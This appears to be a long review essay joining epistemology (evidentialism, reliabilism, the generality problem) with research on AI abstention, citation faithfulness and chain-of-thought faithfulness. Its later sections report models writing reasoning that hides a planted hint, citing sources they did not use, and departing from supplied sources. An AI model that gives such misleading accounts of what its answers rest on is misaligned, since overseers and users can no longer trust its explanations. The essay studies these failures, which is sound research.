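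When GPT-4o could decline to answer, it left out more than half the questions, but the share of its answers that were right rose only from 63.7 to 69.1 percent. If a wrong answer lost 3 points, GPT-4o would have scored −0.45 per question when it had to answer everything and −0.10 when it could decline, so it would still have done better by never answering.

Kumaran and colleagues also changed the confidence signal in Google's Gemma 3 27B. They compared the network's activity on questions where it strongly preferred an answer to declining with its activity on questions where the preference was weaker. They then added or subtracted the difference while the model worked on new questions. The model declined 66.5 percent of the time when they lowered its confidence as far as they could, and 7.0 percent when they raised it as far as they could. This shows that the signal affects the decision, but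 the signal may include a tendency to decline as well as confidence in an answer, because they chose the two groups of questions partly by how likely the model was to decline.

Some small models rarely decline to answer, but their behaviour can still reveal uncertainty. In *Second Guess*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave four models multiple-choice questions with and without "I don't know" as an extra option. The models rarely chose it, but they often switched to a different answer when it was there. On one benchmark, a Qwen model changed 2 of its wrong answers to "I don't know" and 21 to another answer. Treating every switch as a refusal to answer cut the share of questions with wrong answers from 40 to 20 percent, but also discarded some right answers.

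Telling a model how it will be scored can help it decide when to answer. Zong and colleagues told GPT-5 mini that it would gain 1 point for a right answer, lose 1 for a wrong one and gain 0.4 for saying "I don't know". They also asked it to state its confidence and gave it principles of honesty. The share of questions it answered fell from 97 to 56.4 percent, and the share of its answers that were wrong fell from 53.3 to 35.5 percent. Under this scoring, answering has a higher expected score than saying "I don't know" only when confidence is above 70 percent, so a well-calibrated model that followed this rule would get at most about 30 percent of its answers wrong. Keeping only the answers in which the model had stated the most confidence worked slightly better, with 32.3 percent wrong for the same number of answers.

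### Training models to decline

Earlier researchers tried to train a single model to follow whatever threshold the user set, but it behaved much the same at every threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces this to a common training method. The method scores several responses to the same question, subtracts their average score from each, and divides the results by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary. Suppose two responses say "I don't know" and two are wrong. If a wrong answer loses 1 point, the scores are 0, 0, −1 and −1, and the adjusted scores are 1, 1, −1 and −1. If it loses 9 points, the adjusted scores are the same, so the model can't learn from these responses that the second penalty is nine times as large.

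The researchers left out the division and reduced the scores at high thresholds so that the largest penalties would not dominate training. When they raised the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, a small Qwen model trained this way declined about 49 percent of the questions, up from 19 percent, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68 to 81 percent. That is still short of the 90 percent that the highest threshold requires.

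A model that has learned when to decline one set of questions may not do as well on another. Terven and colleagues used 2,000 quiz questions to train a separate copy of Qwen3-14B to judge which of the original model's answers to show, leaving the answers themselves unchanged. They compared this with asking the original model whether its answer was true and calibrating its response. On new questions from the same set, the trained judge showed answers to 30.9 percent, and 14.5 percent of those answers were wrong. The other method showed answers to 20.2 percent, of which 23.0 percent were wrong.

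On another set, NQ-Open, 43.0 percent of the answers shown by the trained judge were wrong. Its average score was −0.012, better than the simpler method's −0.031 but below the 0 for never answering. On both sets, the judge was better than the original model at ranking right answers above wrong ones. But it was calibrated on the first set, and a confidence that is accurate for one kind of question may be too high for another. Some of the marking was also wrong, and when a reviewer corrected a sample of the marks, the score on NQ-Open rose to −0.004, too close to 0 to show whether answering was better or worse than never answering.

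### Giving a vaguer answer

An answerer who declines to answer withholds what they do know. Someone who is sure that Elizabeth I died in 1603 but unsure of the day can give just the year. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, trained four models to do this, mainly with questions about when and where famous people were born and died. They asked a model each question 20 times and looked for the most precise answer that at least 16 of its responses agreed on. If the responses gave different days but the same year, they trained the model to give the year, and if the responses agreed on nothing, they trained it to say that it didn't know.

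The scoring rule took away 1 point for a wrong answer and gave 0 for no answer. A correct full date earned 1 point, and vaguer correct answers earned less, depending on how far they narrowed down a period of 1,000 years. Like Dorst and Mandelkern's theory of guessing, this rule balances being right against being informative. A year is one thousandth of the period and a day is about one 365,000th, so a correct year earns log 1,000 / log 365,000, or about 0.54 points. A correct century earns 0.18. Someone who is certain of the year should therefore risk a full date only if they are more than 77 percent sure of it, since at 77 percent the expected score is 0.77 − 0.23, which is also 0.54.

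Before training, the small model Ministral 3 3B got 38 percent of the dates right and scored −0.24 on average. Shortening its full dates to years raised its accuracy to 75 percent and its score to 0.15, which means many of its wrong dates had contained the right year. Training the model instead gave a slightly lower accuracy of 70 percent but a higher score of 0.30, because it could still give a full date when its responses agreed on one. Training raised the score of Gemma 4 31B, the largest of the four models, from −0.03 to 0.16, but shortening its dates to years would have raised it to 0.30.

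On other kinds of questions, all four models gave vaguer answers more often when they had been less confident before training. But Gemma also replaced many of its refusals with wrong answers. And if a model had wrongly learned that Elizabeth died in 1558, all 20 of its responses might give that year, and this training would teach it to keep giving that answer.

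## Rational grounding: reasons or reliability

Owen is certain that Elizabeth died in 1603 but doesn't know it. His classmate Priya, who looked up the date in a good reference book, does. Priya has grounding that Owen lacks. Grounding is whatever makes it reasonable, and not arbitrary, to hold an answer. In the justified-true-belief schema, "justified" refers to this grounding.

Philosophers have two main accounts of what makes a belief grounded. Under the first, Priya's belief is grounded because she has good evidence for the date. Under the second, it is grounded because she found the date by a method that usually gives right answers. She meets both conditions, so to choose between the accounts we need to look at people who meet only one.

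### Evidence that fits the belief

Evidentialism is the view that whether a belief is justified depends only on the believer's evidence. Feldman and Conee (1985), in *Evidentialism*, put it as a condition on attitudes, by which they mean believing a proposition, disbelieving it or suspending judgement:

An attitude towards a proposition is justified for a person at a given time if and only if it fits the evidence the person has at that time.

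If you look at a green lawn in daylight, believing that something green is in front of you fits your evidence. If you have tasted sugar, disbelieving that it is sour fits your evidence. Nobody has evidence about whether the number of ducks in the world is even or odd, so the fitting attitude is to suspend judgement. Owen has no evidence about the year Elizabeth died either, so suspending judgement is also the fitting attitude for him, however sure he has become.

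Whether a person meets the condition doesn't depend on how well he has behaved. Hilary Kornblith imagined a conceited young physicist who gives a talk and is too pleased with himself to hear a senior colleague's devastating objection. Kornblith thinks the physicist's belief in his theory is no longer justified. Feldman and Conee reply that whether it is justified depends on what he noticed. If he realised that a senior colleague was objecting, he has some evidence against his theory. If he was lost in thought and noticed nothing, his evidence hasn't changed since before the talk, so his belief is as justified as it was then, even though he may be an unpleasant man who doesn't care enough about the truth.

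Whether a belief is justified doesn't depend on whether people can help holding it or whether it does them any good. A paranoid man who can't stop believing that someone is spying on him may deserve no blame, but his belief is still unjustified. And a woman with good evidence that her husband is unfaithful may be better off not believing it, even though her evidence supports it.

Jean, the quiz-taker who thinks he knows no history, is a problem for this view. Most people who know when Elizabeth died have forgotten where they learned it, but an evidentialist can count their feeling of remembering as evidence. Jean doesn't have that feeling, so suspending judgement seems to be the fitting attitude for him. If he knows the date anyway, something other than his present evidence must ground his answer.

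### A process that usually yields truths

Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, argues that a belief is justified by the reliability of the process that produced it. He contrasts processes that plainly don't justify beliefs and often lead to error, such as wishful thinking, confused reasoning, hasty generalisation and guesswork, with processes that do justify them and mostly lead to truth, such as perception, memory, introspection and good reasoning. More reliable processes also justify beliefs more strongly. Someone who had a good look at a mountain goat from 30 yards away is more justified in believing it was a goat than someone who glimpsed it from far off, and people make fewer mistakes at 30 yards.

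This is reliabilism as a theory of justification. Goldman has to refine it, because even perfect reasoning will lead to false conclusions if it starts from false premises. He calls a process conditionally reliable if enough of the beliefs that come out of it are true whenever the beliefs that go in are true. His theory then has two clauses:

- A belief is justified if it results from a reliable process that does not start from other beliefs, as perception does not.
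- A belief is also justified if it results from a conditionally reliable process that starts from other beliefs, as reasoning does, and those other beliefs are justified.

For Goldman, a belief is justified only if a reliable process produced it. He doesn't say how reliable the process has to be, because he thinks our ordinary idea of justification is vague about this. The process need not be perfectly reliable, so a justified belief can be false.

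We can apply this to the four question-answering systems if we treat their answers as beliefs for now. The system that picks one of 200 years at random uses a very unreliable process. The system that added fifty years to 1553 used a conditionally reliable process, so its answer is justified only if the two numbers are. If it made them up, its answer is unjustified. If it took both from an excellent encyclopedia that misprinted them, its answer is justified, but true only by luck.

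Jean's belief is more likely to count as justified under reliabilism than under evidentialism, because lessons and memory are normally reliable ways to learn the truth. Goldman holds that a belief acquired and kept in good ways stays justified after the person has forgotten the evidence for it. Mattey (2002) uses the same example in *Externalism and the Truth Connection*, writing that a person who says from memory that Queen Elizabeth died in 1603 is connected to the truth in a way that many people would count as knowledge.

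Some justified beliefs may not come from a reliable process. Keith Lehrer and Stewart Cohen imagined someone whom a demon deceives about everything she perceives. She is as careful as anyone could be, but almost everything she believes about her surroundings is false. They think her beliefs are justified, because she has done the best she can. Goldman responded in 1988 that her beliefs are justified in the sense of being blameless, but not in the sense of being well formed. Mattey points out that the example doesn't show that knowledge requires the blameless kind of justification, because everyone agrees that the demon's victim doesn't know what is around her.

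### Having grounds and using them

Suppose Tom has read police reports showing that a certain district is dangerous, but he ignores them. He believes the district is dangerous because he once saw a black cat there. His belief is true and fits his evidence, but it isn't based on that evidence. He would have believed the same about the safest street in town if he had seen a black cat there.

Basing is the relation between a belief and the ground from which the person actually reached it. Tom has good grounds, but he bases his belief on the cat. Feldman and Conee's condition requires an attitude to fit the evidence, and Tom's does. To explain why Tom doesn't know that the district is dangerous, an evidentialist therefore has to add that knowing something requires believing it because of the evidence.

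Goldman holds that whether a belief is justified depends on what caused it. He argues that any theory that leaves out causes will fail, because someone can always meet its conditions and still hold the belief for a silly reason. For example, a man called Nelson might believe a complicated mathematical truth because of badly confused reasoning. His belief is unjustified even though it could not have been false, contrary to the view of some philosophers that any belief that could not be false is justified.

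Goldman also separates two uses of the word "justified". When we tell someone undecided that they would be justified in believing something, we mean that they could reach that belief in a good way from where they are now. When we call a belief justified, we mean that the person did reach it in a good way. Tom would be justified in believing that the district is dangerous, but his actual belief is not justified. Goldman thinks the second use is the one that matters for knowledge.

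Lehrer disagrees that the cause of a belief matters to whether it is knowledge. In his example, Mr Raco believes out of racial prejudice that members of a certain race are prone to a certain disease. He later becomes a doctor and finds good medical evidence that they are. He still believes it because of his prejudice, but Lehrer thinks he now knows it. Reliabilists usually reply that evidence can sustain a belief it didn't cause, so Raco would still believe this if he lost his prejudice. Lehrer then changes the example so that if Raco lost his prejudice, his view of the world would shatter and he would lose this belief too.

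Mattey has a better reply. Lehrer distinguishes Raco's conviction from his acceptance of the claim as a doctor who has weighed the evidence. Prejudice causes the conviction, but weighing the evidence causes the acceptance, and that is a good cause. This also explains why Raco seems so different from Tom, who has never weighed the police reports.

The same distinction applies to question-answering systems. A system given a sound record of Elizabeth's death may still draw its answer from another source, so researchers have to test whether it used the record.

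### Norman, Truetemp and the chicken-sexer

Tom has good evidence but doesn't use it. Critics of reliabilism have invented several opposite cases, in which a person is reliable but has no evidence at all.

In 1980 Laurence BonJour imagined a man named Norman, who is a completely reliable clairvoyant about certain subjects. Norman has no evidence for or against the claim that clairvoyance exists or that he has it. One day his clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York City. BonJour thinks Norman is irrational to go on believing this, because from Norman's own point of view he has no way of knowing where the President is.

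In Lehrer's example, a surgeon puts a tiny, very accurate thermometer in Mr Truetemp's head without telling him. It makes him think of the right temperature and accept it without reflection. He is slightly puzzled that he thinks about the temperature so much, but he never checks whether these thoughts are correct. He now thinks it is 104 degrees, and it is. Lehrer says that Truetemp surely doesn't know this.

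In an older example, a chicken-sexer sorts newly hatched chicks into males and females and is nearly always right, but she can't say how she does it. People are usually more willing to say that she knows than to say that Norman knows. One possible reason is her record. If farmers have raised thousands of the chicks she sorted, she has excellent evidence that she can do it. A beginner who is just as accurate, but has never learned how any of her chicks turned out, is much more like Norman. So Norman seems to lack a reason to trust his power, rather than an explanation of it.

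Goldman's 1979 paper already contains a possible answer. He imagines that Jones's parents, whom Jones has excellent reason to trust, falsely tell him that his memories of being seven years old are almost all mistaken. Jones ignores them and keeps believing what he remembers. His memory is fine, but his beliefs about that year no longer seem justified. Goldman therefore adds that a belief is justified only if the person had no other reliable process available, such as thinking properly about their evidence, that would have led them to give it up. Norman could have asked himself how he would know where the President was. If that would have made him drop the belief, it is not justified.

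Wallis also defends reliabilism in *Internalism and Irrationality*, but complains that replies of this kind look ad hoc. Reliabilists who use the added condition to deny that Norman knows may also have to deny that Jean knows the date. Jean thinks he never learned any history, and proper reflection on what he thinks might well lead him to distrust the date.

Wallis prefers to attack the examples. He argues that a story about a clairvoyant is biased because most adults don't believe in clairvoyance. He asks us to imagine instead that Norm forms a belief by "process P", which is perfectly reliable, and has no other information for or against the belief. He doubts that anyone has a firm opinion about whether Norm knows. This is a fair point about Norman, but it doesn't help with Truetemp, because people already accept that thermometers work.

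### What our reactions are worth

Goldman shares the intuition that Norman-like characters and Truetemp don't know, but later tried to explain it away. He suggested that people judge a belief by comparing how it was formed with familiar good methods, such as seeing, and bad ones, such as wishful thinking. Truetemp's method matches none of the good ones. Nagel (2012), in *Knowledge and Reliability*, objects that this could explain a lack of any intuition about Truetemp, but not the negative intuition we have.

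Her own explanation starts from the difference between automatic and controlled thinking. You recognise a friend's face at once and couldn't list the features you went by. You do long division in steps, are aware of each one, and can stop halfway. You can answer many questions either way. If someone asks what you had for breakfast, you just answer, but if the police ask because someone has died of poisoning, you stop and try to make sure you aren't thinking of yesterday. This checking is reliable only if you have something to check against, such as a memory of where you were sitting.

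Nagel points out that Lehrer's story has two stages: the device makes Truetemp think of a temperature, and then he accepts it. The thought is odd and puzzles him, so we naturally imagine him stopping to consider it, like the witness with the police. But he accepts it with no evidence to judge it by, and people who do that are not generally reliable. He would still have accepted the thermometer's readings if they had been off by ten degrees. On this reading, Truetemp's belief is not reliably formed, so a reliabilist can agree that he doesn't know.

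Lehrer's defenders could change the story again, so that the device makes Truetemp accept a reading only when it is accurate. Nagel replies that acceptance as we know it works on what a person is aware of, so this would be something else. That reply seems weak, since they could add that Truetemp's mind now works differently.

Nagel has a stronger argument, which also covers Norman. BonJour first describes Norman as simply coming to have a belief, then asks what Norman would think if he reflected on it. A reflective Norman would be wrong to keep the belief, but it doesn't follow that the unreflective Norman was wrong to have it. Once we have imagined him searching his mind for reasons, though, it is hard to stop imagining him that way, because people tend to read their own concerns into others. Nagel concludes that our reaction to Norman is poor evidence about unreflective beliefs, and that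 there may be nothing wrong with being blindly reliable.

This weakens the case against reliabilism, but it doesn't show that Norman knows where the President is. It also applies less well to people answering questions. Someone who asks when Elizabeth died may then ask "Are you sure?", which puts the answerer in the frame of mind where, by Nagel's own account, it matters whether they have reasons.

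Mattey thinks the two sides are describing different things. He borrows Ernest Sosa's distinction between animal knowledge, which requires only a suitable connection with the truth, and reflective knowledge, which also requires some view of how good that connection is. Truetemp and Jean could both have animal knowledge without reflective knowledge. Mattey calls it sterile to argue over which kind is really knowledge. He may be right, but a person who wants an answer still has to decide which kind to ask for.

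### The space of reasons

In a 1956 passage that McDowell quotes, the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars argued that when we call a state knowledge, we place it in "the logical space of reasons", where people justify or can justify what they say, rather than describe it empirically. According to Sellars, a person's knowledge can't be described completely without mentioning reasons, as a thermometer's reading can.

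Brandom illustrates the idea with a parrot that has learned to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red. A person who says "That's red" on the same occasions is no more accurate. Both have what Brandom calls a reliable differential responsive disposition, meaning that they reliably respond differently to different things. But the person can also tell what follows from the remark, such as that the thing is coloured and isn't green, and what would count for or against it. The parrot can't use the word as a reason for anything, so Brandom denies that it has the concept of red or believes that anything is red.

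He says much the same about very young children. If a twenty-month-old says "The house is on fire," he has not claimed that it is. His seven-year-old sister could make that claim with the same words, because she knows that a kitchen full of smoke would be evidence for it and that the family would have to get out. So for Brandom, the belief condition on knowledge already requires understanding what one believes.

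We could train a parrot to squawk "1603" whenever it heard "Queen Elizabeth", and it would be as accurate as Priya. But Priya can work out that Elizabeth was already dead when the Gunpowder Plot failed in 1605, and that a genuine letter from Elizabeth dated 1604 would show that the book was wrong.

Goldman would disagree with some of this, because he takes it as obvious that animals and young children have justified beliefs. A theory that denies that a dog has beliefs about where its bowl is does seem too demanding. Brandom allows that we can speak loosely of what animals believe and know, but he thinks these states only resemble real belief and knowledge. Brandom's view is easier to accept for answers to questions, because an answer is a claim made in words, and it is reasonable to expect someone who makes a claim to understand it.

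Brandom concedes to reliabilism that a person who can give and understand reasons in general may know a particular thing without having a reason for it. If a farmer has found that a chicken-sexer is nearly always right, he can say that she knows which chicks are male, even if she thinks she is guessing. The farmer has the reason she lacks, which is her reliability. But Brandom denies that reasons don't matter to knowledge at all. He holds that cases like the chicken-sexer's must be exceptions, because creatures who never gave or understood reasons would have no beliefs that could be reliable.

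Zalabardo (2017), in *Inferentialism and knowledge*, argues that Brandom has not made a good case for treating knowledge without reasons as an exception. Brandom's argument does seem to have a gap. Even if nobody can have beliefs without sometimes giving reasons, a person could give them only now and then, enough to understand what "male" and "red" mean, and get nearly everything else they know from sight and memory without a reason for any of it.

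### Which figure counts?

Reliabilists have a problem of their own, called the generality problem, which Goldman was the first to point out. Any belief results from many processes at once, depending on how broadly we describe them. Priya used a book, but we could also say she used a reference book, a history book or the third book from the left. These processes may differ greatly in reliability, so reliabilists have to say which one counts.

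Suppose a question-answering system says that Elizabeth died in 1603, and its makers have tested it on 900 questions.

| Questions about | Asked | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monarchs | 500 | 480 | 96% |
| Obscure people | 400 | 240 | 60% |
| All of them | 900 | 720 | 80% |

If a process must be right nine times out of ten to justify a belief, the answer "1603" is justified when we count it among the system's answers about monarchs, but not when we count it among all its answers.

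The overall figure is not a good choice because it depends on what the testers happened to ask. If they had asked about 100 monarchs and 800 obscure people, the system would have got 96 and 480 of them right, only 64 percent overall, even though it would handle questions about Elizabeth in the same way.

A very narrow description of the process is worse. If the system says 1603 every time someone asks about Elizabeth, it is right 100 percent of the time on that question, but so is Owen. To avoid this problem, Goldman suggested that a process should count only if it can work on beliefs about anything. For example, he thinks believing whatever the Pope asserts would not by itself justify anyone's beliefs, even if the Pope were infallible. But applied strictly, this suggestion would also rule out "answering questions about monarchs" and take us back to 80 percent. That seems wrong too, because,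 as Mattey notes, people can have an excellent memory for some subjects and a terrible one for others.

Wallis proposes to settle the matter by looking at the task and the method the answerer uses. He describes a city dweller who can recognise red barns but not barns of any other colour. If this person has a separate method for recognising red barns, we should judge that method by the cases in which they use it, and then they can know that a red building is a barn. By the same reasoning, if our system looks up monarchs in royal records and answers everything else from memory, 96 percent is the right figure. If it answers every question the same way, there is less reason to treat monarchs separately. Wallis admits that well-informed people could still disagree about exactly what the task is.

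Brandom thinks no solution of this kind can work. In an example of his that Zalabardo quotes, a man looks at a barn and believes that it is one. It is the only real barn in the county, and the other 999 are facades that look just like barns from the road. The state's other 99 counties have only real barns, while the other 49 states are full of facades. If every county has 1,000 of these buildings, real barns make up 0.1 percent of them in the county, 99 percent in the state and about 2 percent in the country. Brandom concludes that the man is reliable in the state but unreliable in the county and the country, and that nothing in the world itself determines which area to use.

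Zalabardo replies that we don't need to choose an area. In his version of the theory, what matters is sensitivity, measured as the probability that the man would not believe there was a barn in front of him if there were none. Let *f* be the probability that he is facing a facade, given that he is not facing a barn. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that he sees through a facade 2 percent of the time and correctly judges an empty field 99 percent of the time. The sensitivity of his belief is then

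0.02 · *f* + 0.99 · (1 − *f*).

If *f* is 0.9, this comes to about 0.12, and he doesn't know. If *f* is 0.01, it is 0.98. A facade a thousand miles away hardly affects *f*, because he is unlikely to be standing in front of it, but one around the corner affects *f* considerably. Distance therefore matters by degrees, and we don't need to set a cutoff.

This improves on counting barns by county. But it assumes there is one correct probability that the man will end up in front of a given facade. He may live in the county and also sell roofing all over the state, and those two facts suggest different probabilities. Zalabardo would need a probability based on everything about the man, and it isn't obvious that there is one.

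Another danger is that people will choose whichever description gives the verdict they already want. Mattey warns that if reliabilists do this, reliability no longer explains anything about knowledge. Nagel adds that this would not surprise those who, like Williamson, think knowledge can't be explained in terms of belief, because they expect our sense of what counts as one way of thinking to already depend on our sense of what it is to know.

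Someone who only wants to decide whether to trust the system should probably use the 96 percent figure, because they know the question is about a monarch and have no figure for anything narrower. That figure gives the person asking evidence that the answer is right, but it doesn't show that this particular answer is well grounded. The system might have read one of its 480 right answers about monarchs in a sound record and got another by adding fifty years to 1553. Both count equally towards the 96 percent, so to tell them apart we have to find out where each answer came from.

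## What an AI system's answer can rest on

When a language model answers 1603, the year may come from what training left in its weights, from a document it retrieved or from a calculation. Some answers also come with a proof or an example that anyone can check. Each of these can support an answer but can also fail. A system may also show a citation or a page of reasoning that had little to do with how it reached the answer.

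### What training text leaves behind

In *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, Brett Reynolds (2026) distinguishes inherited from live constraints on a system's answers. Inherited constraints come from before training, when the people who wrote the training text observed things, measured them and corrected one another. Training preserves some of the effects. A live constraint requires something through which a newly discovered mistake can still change the answer, such as a search engine, a sensor or a human reviewer. Reynolds therefore assesses a model together with whatever records, tools and reviewers it has for the task.

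Inherited constraint works well for the date of Elizabeth I's death. Historians have checked the date against records from the time, and many books repeat it, so a model trained on those books will normally give the right year. But if an archivist proved the date wrong, the model's weights would not change, and it would still answer 1603.

Learning from text is not enough by itself to make a model's right answers knowledge. Propagandists also revise their work, but to please an audience or a party rather than to fit the facts. A model trained on propaganda learns from those revisions, and they give nobody a reason to expect its answers to be true.

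Reynolds expects models that rely only on training to do well on facts that many texts repeat and that rarely change, and badly on recent events, obscure sources and new measurements. He also expects them to reproduce the general style of records better than exact quotations, reference numbers and lists of authors. In his example, the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" has strong support if it comes from a calibrated instrument whose errors would show up in later checks, but weak support if a model writes it because such numbers are common in reports of that kind. The sentence could be true in both cases. Asking the model ten times and taking the most frequent answer would add no new evidence from the sample.

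*Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026), a post on John D. Cook's blog, gives an example of an inherited answer that had gone out of date. In July 2026 a mathematician announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim in algebra. A couple of days later, Cook asked Claude whether most mathematicians had believed the conjecture before the announcement. Claude replied that nobody had found a counterexample and that the problem was still open, which had been true for more than eighty years. It also asked whether Cook had a source. A source would have given Claude a live route to the answer, but perhaps only for that conversation. As Reynolds points out, a correction in a chat doesn't change the model's weights, so the next user may get the old answer.

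### Documents and tools

Connecting a search engine to a system does not guarantee that the system can correct its mistakes. Suppose that a system is about to answer 1558 and can search a collection of documents. In Reynolds's account, the search gives it "corrective control" only if all of the following hold to some degree:

1. The search reaches a document that bears on when Elizabeth died.
2. The system can register that the document disagrees with its answer.
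3. The document does not simply repeat the system's own error, as it might if the same model had written it.
4. The disagreement is specific enough to show what needs correcting.
5. The system can change its answer in time.

Reynolds describes a thermometer with a separate monitor that sounds an alarm whenever the readings drift. If everyone ignores the alarm, the setup meets every condition except the last.

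Retrieval often fails at the start. The collection may be out of date, the software may cut a document in half, or it may pick a passage that shares words with the question but doesn't answer it. Reynolds calls a route "decorative" if it looks like a source but doesn't constrain the answer.

Even a relevant document may not support what a system says about it. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) tested a small research agent, a program that searches for sources, reads them and writes a report with citations. The cited sources supported 45 percent of the claims, and 58 percent when the agent saw more of each source. Giving the agent the correct sources did not raise the figure above 58 percent, so bad searching was not the only problem.

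A system may also read a document and reject it. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined models whose task was to stay faithful to a supplied source. It reports that with "opposing" sources, a Claude Sonnet model argued in 65.1 percent of cases that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. GPT-4o's most common failure was to depart from the source without mentioning this in its reasoning, while DeepSeek-V3 stayed faithful 81.3 percent of the time. Rejecting a document can be sensible, as when a misprinted record says that Elizabeth died in 1630 and a model answers 1603 from its weights. But that answer doesn't rest on the record, and a user who assumes it does is wrong about what supports it.

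A calculator can't detect wrong inputs, so it would have given the same sum as the system that added fifty years to 1553. A system can also choose the wrong tool or misread the result. Programming allows a stronger check, because a model can write code, test it and correct it when a test fails, although this check is only as reliable as the tests.

Reynolds predicts that giving a system a new route will help only with questions that need it. He proposes testing this with medical questions. Access to records should help with questions about what the guidelines recommend, and a measuring tool should help with questions about a particular patient's present condition. He has not run the trial, and he admits that a simpler theory, that only the relevant information a system has matters, could predict the same result. His distinction is useful for describing systems, but whether it predicts their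 behaviour better than the simpler theory is not yet clear.

### Citations that come after the answer

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system retrieves documents before it answers. Suppose such a system answers 1603 and cites a reliable record that gives this year. The citation is correct because the record supports the answer, but the model may have produced the year from its weights and then looked for a matching passage. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation faithful only if the document supports the statement and helped to cause it, so a faithful citation names something the answer is based on.

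Faithful and unfaithful citations can look identical, so Wallat and colleagues tested for the difference indirectly. They put a set of factual questions to Command R+, a model designed to answer from retrieved documents. They then took a short phrase from an answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to a different document and asked the question again. The added phrase gave the model no new information, so they assumed that a model that cited only the documents it used would ignore it.

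When the new answer repeated the phrase, Command R+ cited the altered document for it 57 percent of the time if the document was relevant but previously uncited, 55 percent if the model had cited it for something else, and 12 percent if it was a random document.

That is a historical result about a single model, and the experiment had no control in which the researchers added nothing. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the experiment with this control on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one case, the model said that Heath Ledger played the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then copied four words from this answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although it still had the article about Ledger.

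On three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, the added words moved the citation in 14.0, 9.1 and 14.8 percent of cases. Khan and Bhuyan summarize this as roughly one in seven. On a fourth set, based on web pages, the figure was 2.9 percent.

The control mattered most for documents that the model had already cited for something else. Counting every citation, the model cited these documents 100 percent of the time without the added words, because the researchers had picked documents that it cited anyway. With the added words, it cited them 79 to 90 percent of the time, so that high rate doesn't show that the words caused the citations. Wallat and colleagues' 55 percent is hard to interpret because it has no such comparison.

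Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct final answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse on the web pages. This is unsurprising, since the training didn't reward a model for citing the passage it had used. But Khan and Bhuyan gave every model the same five passages, and the agents might behave differently when they do their own searches.

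The test also has a weakness, which Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge. Once the words are in the cartoon summary, a model instructed to answer only from the passages may cite that summary just because it is following those instructions. Even if the model chose its second citation by matching words, it may have used the article about Ledger the first time.

A more direct test, based on another condition that Wallat and colleagues propose, is to change the relevant information in the cited document. If we change 1603 to 1605 in the record, and the system still answers 1603 and cites the record, we can't tell from the citation where the answer came from.

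### Written reasoning and what drives the answer

The steps that many models write out before they answer may not be the grounds for the answer. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, tested this with pairs of opposite questions. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, it reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and answered no. When they asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it also answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. In one of these, it argued that neither place is meaningfully south of the other because they are on different continents. With other pairs, models gave the same film different release dates, each supporting the answer they gave.

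Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if a model mostly gave the same answer to both questions and tended towards that answer on similar questions. Of 4,834 pairs, 13.5 percent were unfaithful for GPT-4o mini, 0.37 percent for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. All three models are several generations old.

The wording of a question might also affect which facts a model recalls, in which case its reasoning could be producing its answers. Arcuschin and colleagues think a bias towards yes or no is more likely, partly because they found traces of it in the models' internal activity before the reasoning began.

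Planted hints provide clearer evidence of what an answer rests on. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers added a suggested answer to the question. The models usually adopted the suggestion and wrote a justification for it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only about 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 percent. In another case, a model was given 4 as the suggested answer to a trigonometry problem. Its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the hint, choosing 0.8 as an intermediate value because this would lead to 4.

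A model sometimes settles on an answer before it finishes reasoning. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the final answer from the internal activity of two large models while they were still reasoning. On a test that mainly requires recall, the probes identified the answer long before the written steps revealed it. On graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1's written steps and internal activity moved towards the answer at about the same rate. Stopping the models once the probes predicted the answer with high confidence shortened the text by up to 80 percent on the recall test and 30 percent on the science test, with similar accuracy. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found that models often settle on an answer in a single step, well before they stop writing.

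Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, looked for a similar difference by damaging the reasoning. They took a correct solution, changed one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. Gemma 2 9B, a small model, then answered wrongly in 3.9 percent of cases on school mathematics problems, 22.3 percent on a test of general knowledge and 40.9 percent on a set of hard reasoning tasks. The kind of change mattered much less than the difficulty of the task. When they changed only numbers, the error rate still rose from 3.9 percent on the school problems to 64.5 percent on harder arithmetic.

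Together with the probe results, this suggests that written reasoning matters more for hard questions than for easy ones. The year Elizabeth died is an easy question, so a page of reasoning that ends in 1603 may have contributed little to the answer. This doesn't quite show that the written steps on easy problems had no effect. If someone alters a line of your working and you still get the right answer, you may have used the original line and then noticed the change or found another way.

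Models' brief explanations of their choices are not much more dependable. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had models choose between options such as two drugs, each rated on four attributes, and name the attribute that mattered most. A formula fitted to a model's earlier choices predicted 80.4 percent of its new ones, so the choices were far from random. But the attribute the model named had the most weight in the formula only 61.0 percent of the time. The formula is an estimate of what drove the choices, so some of the mismatches may come from errors in the formula.

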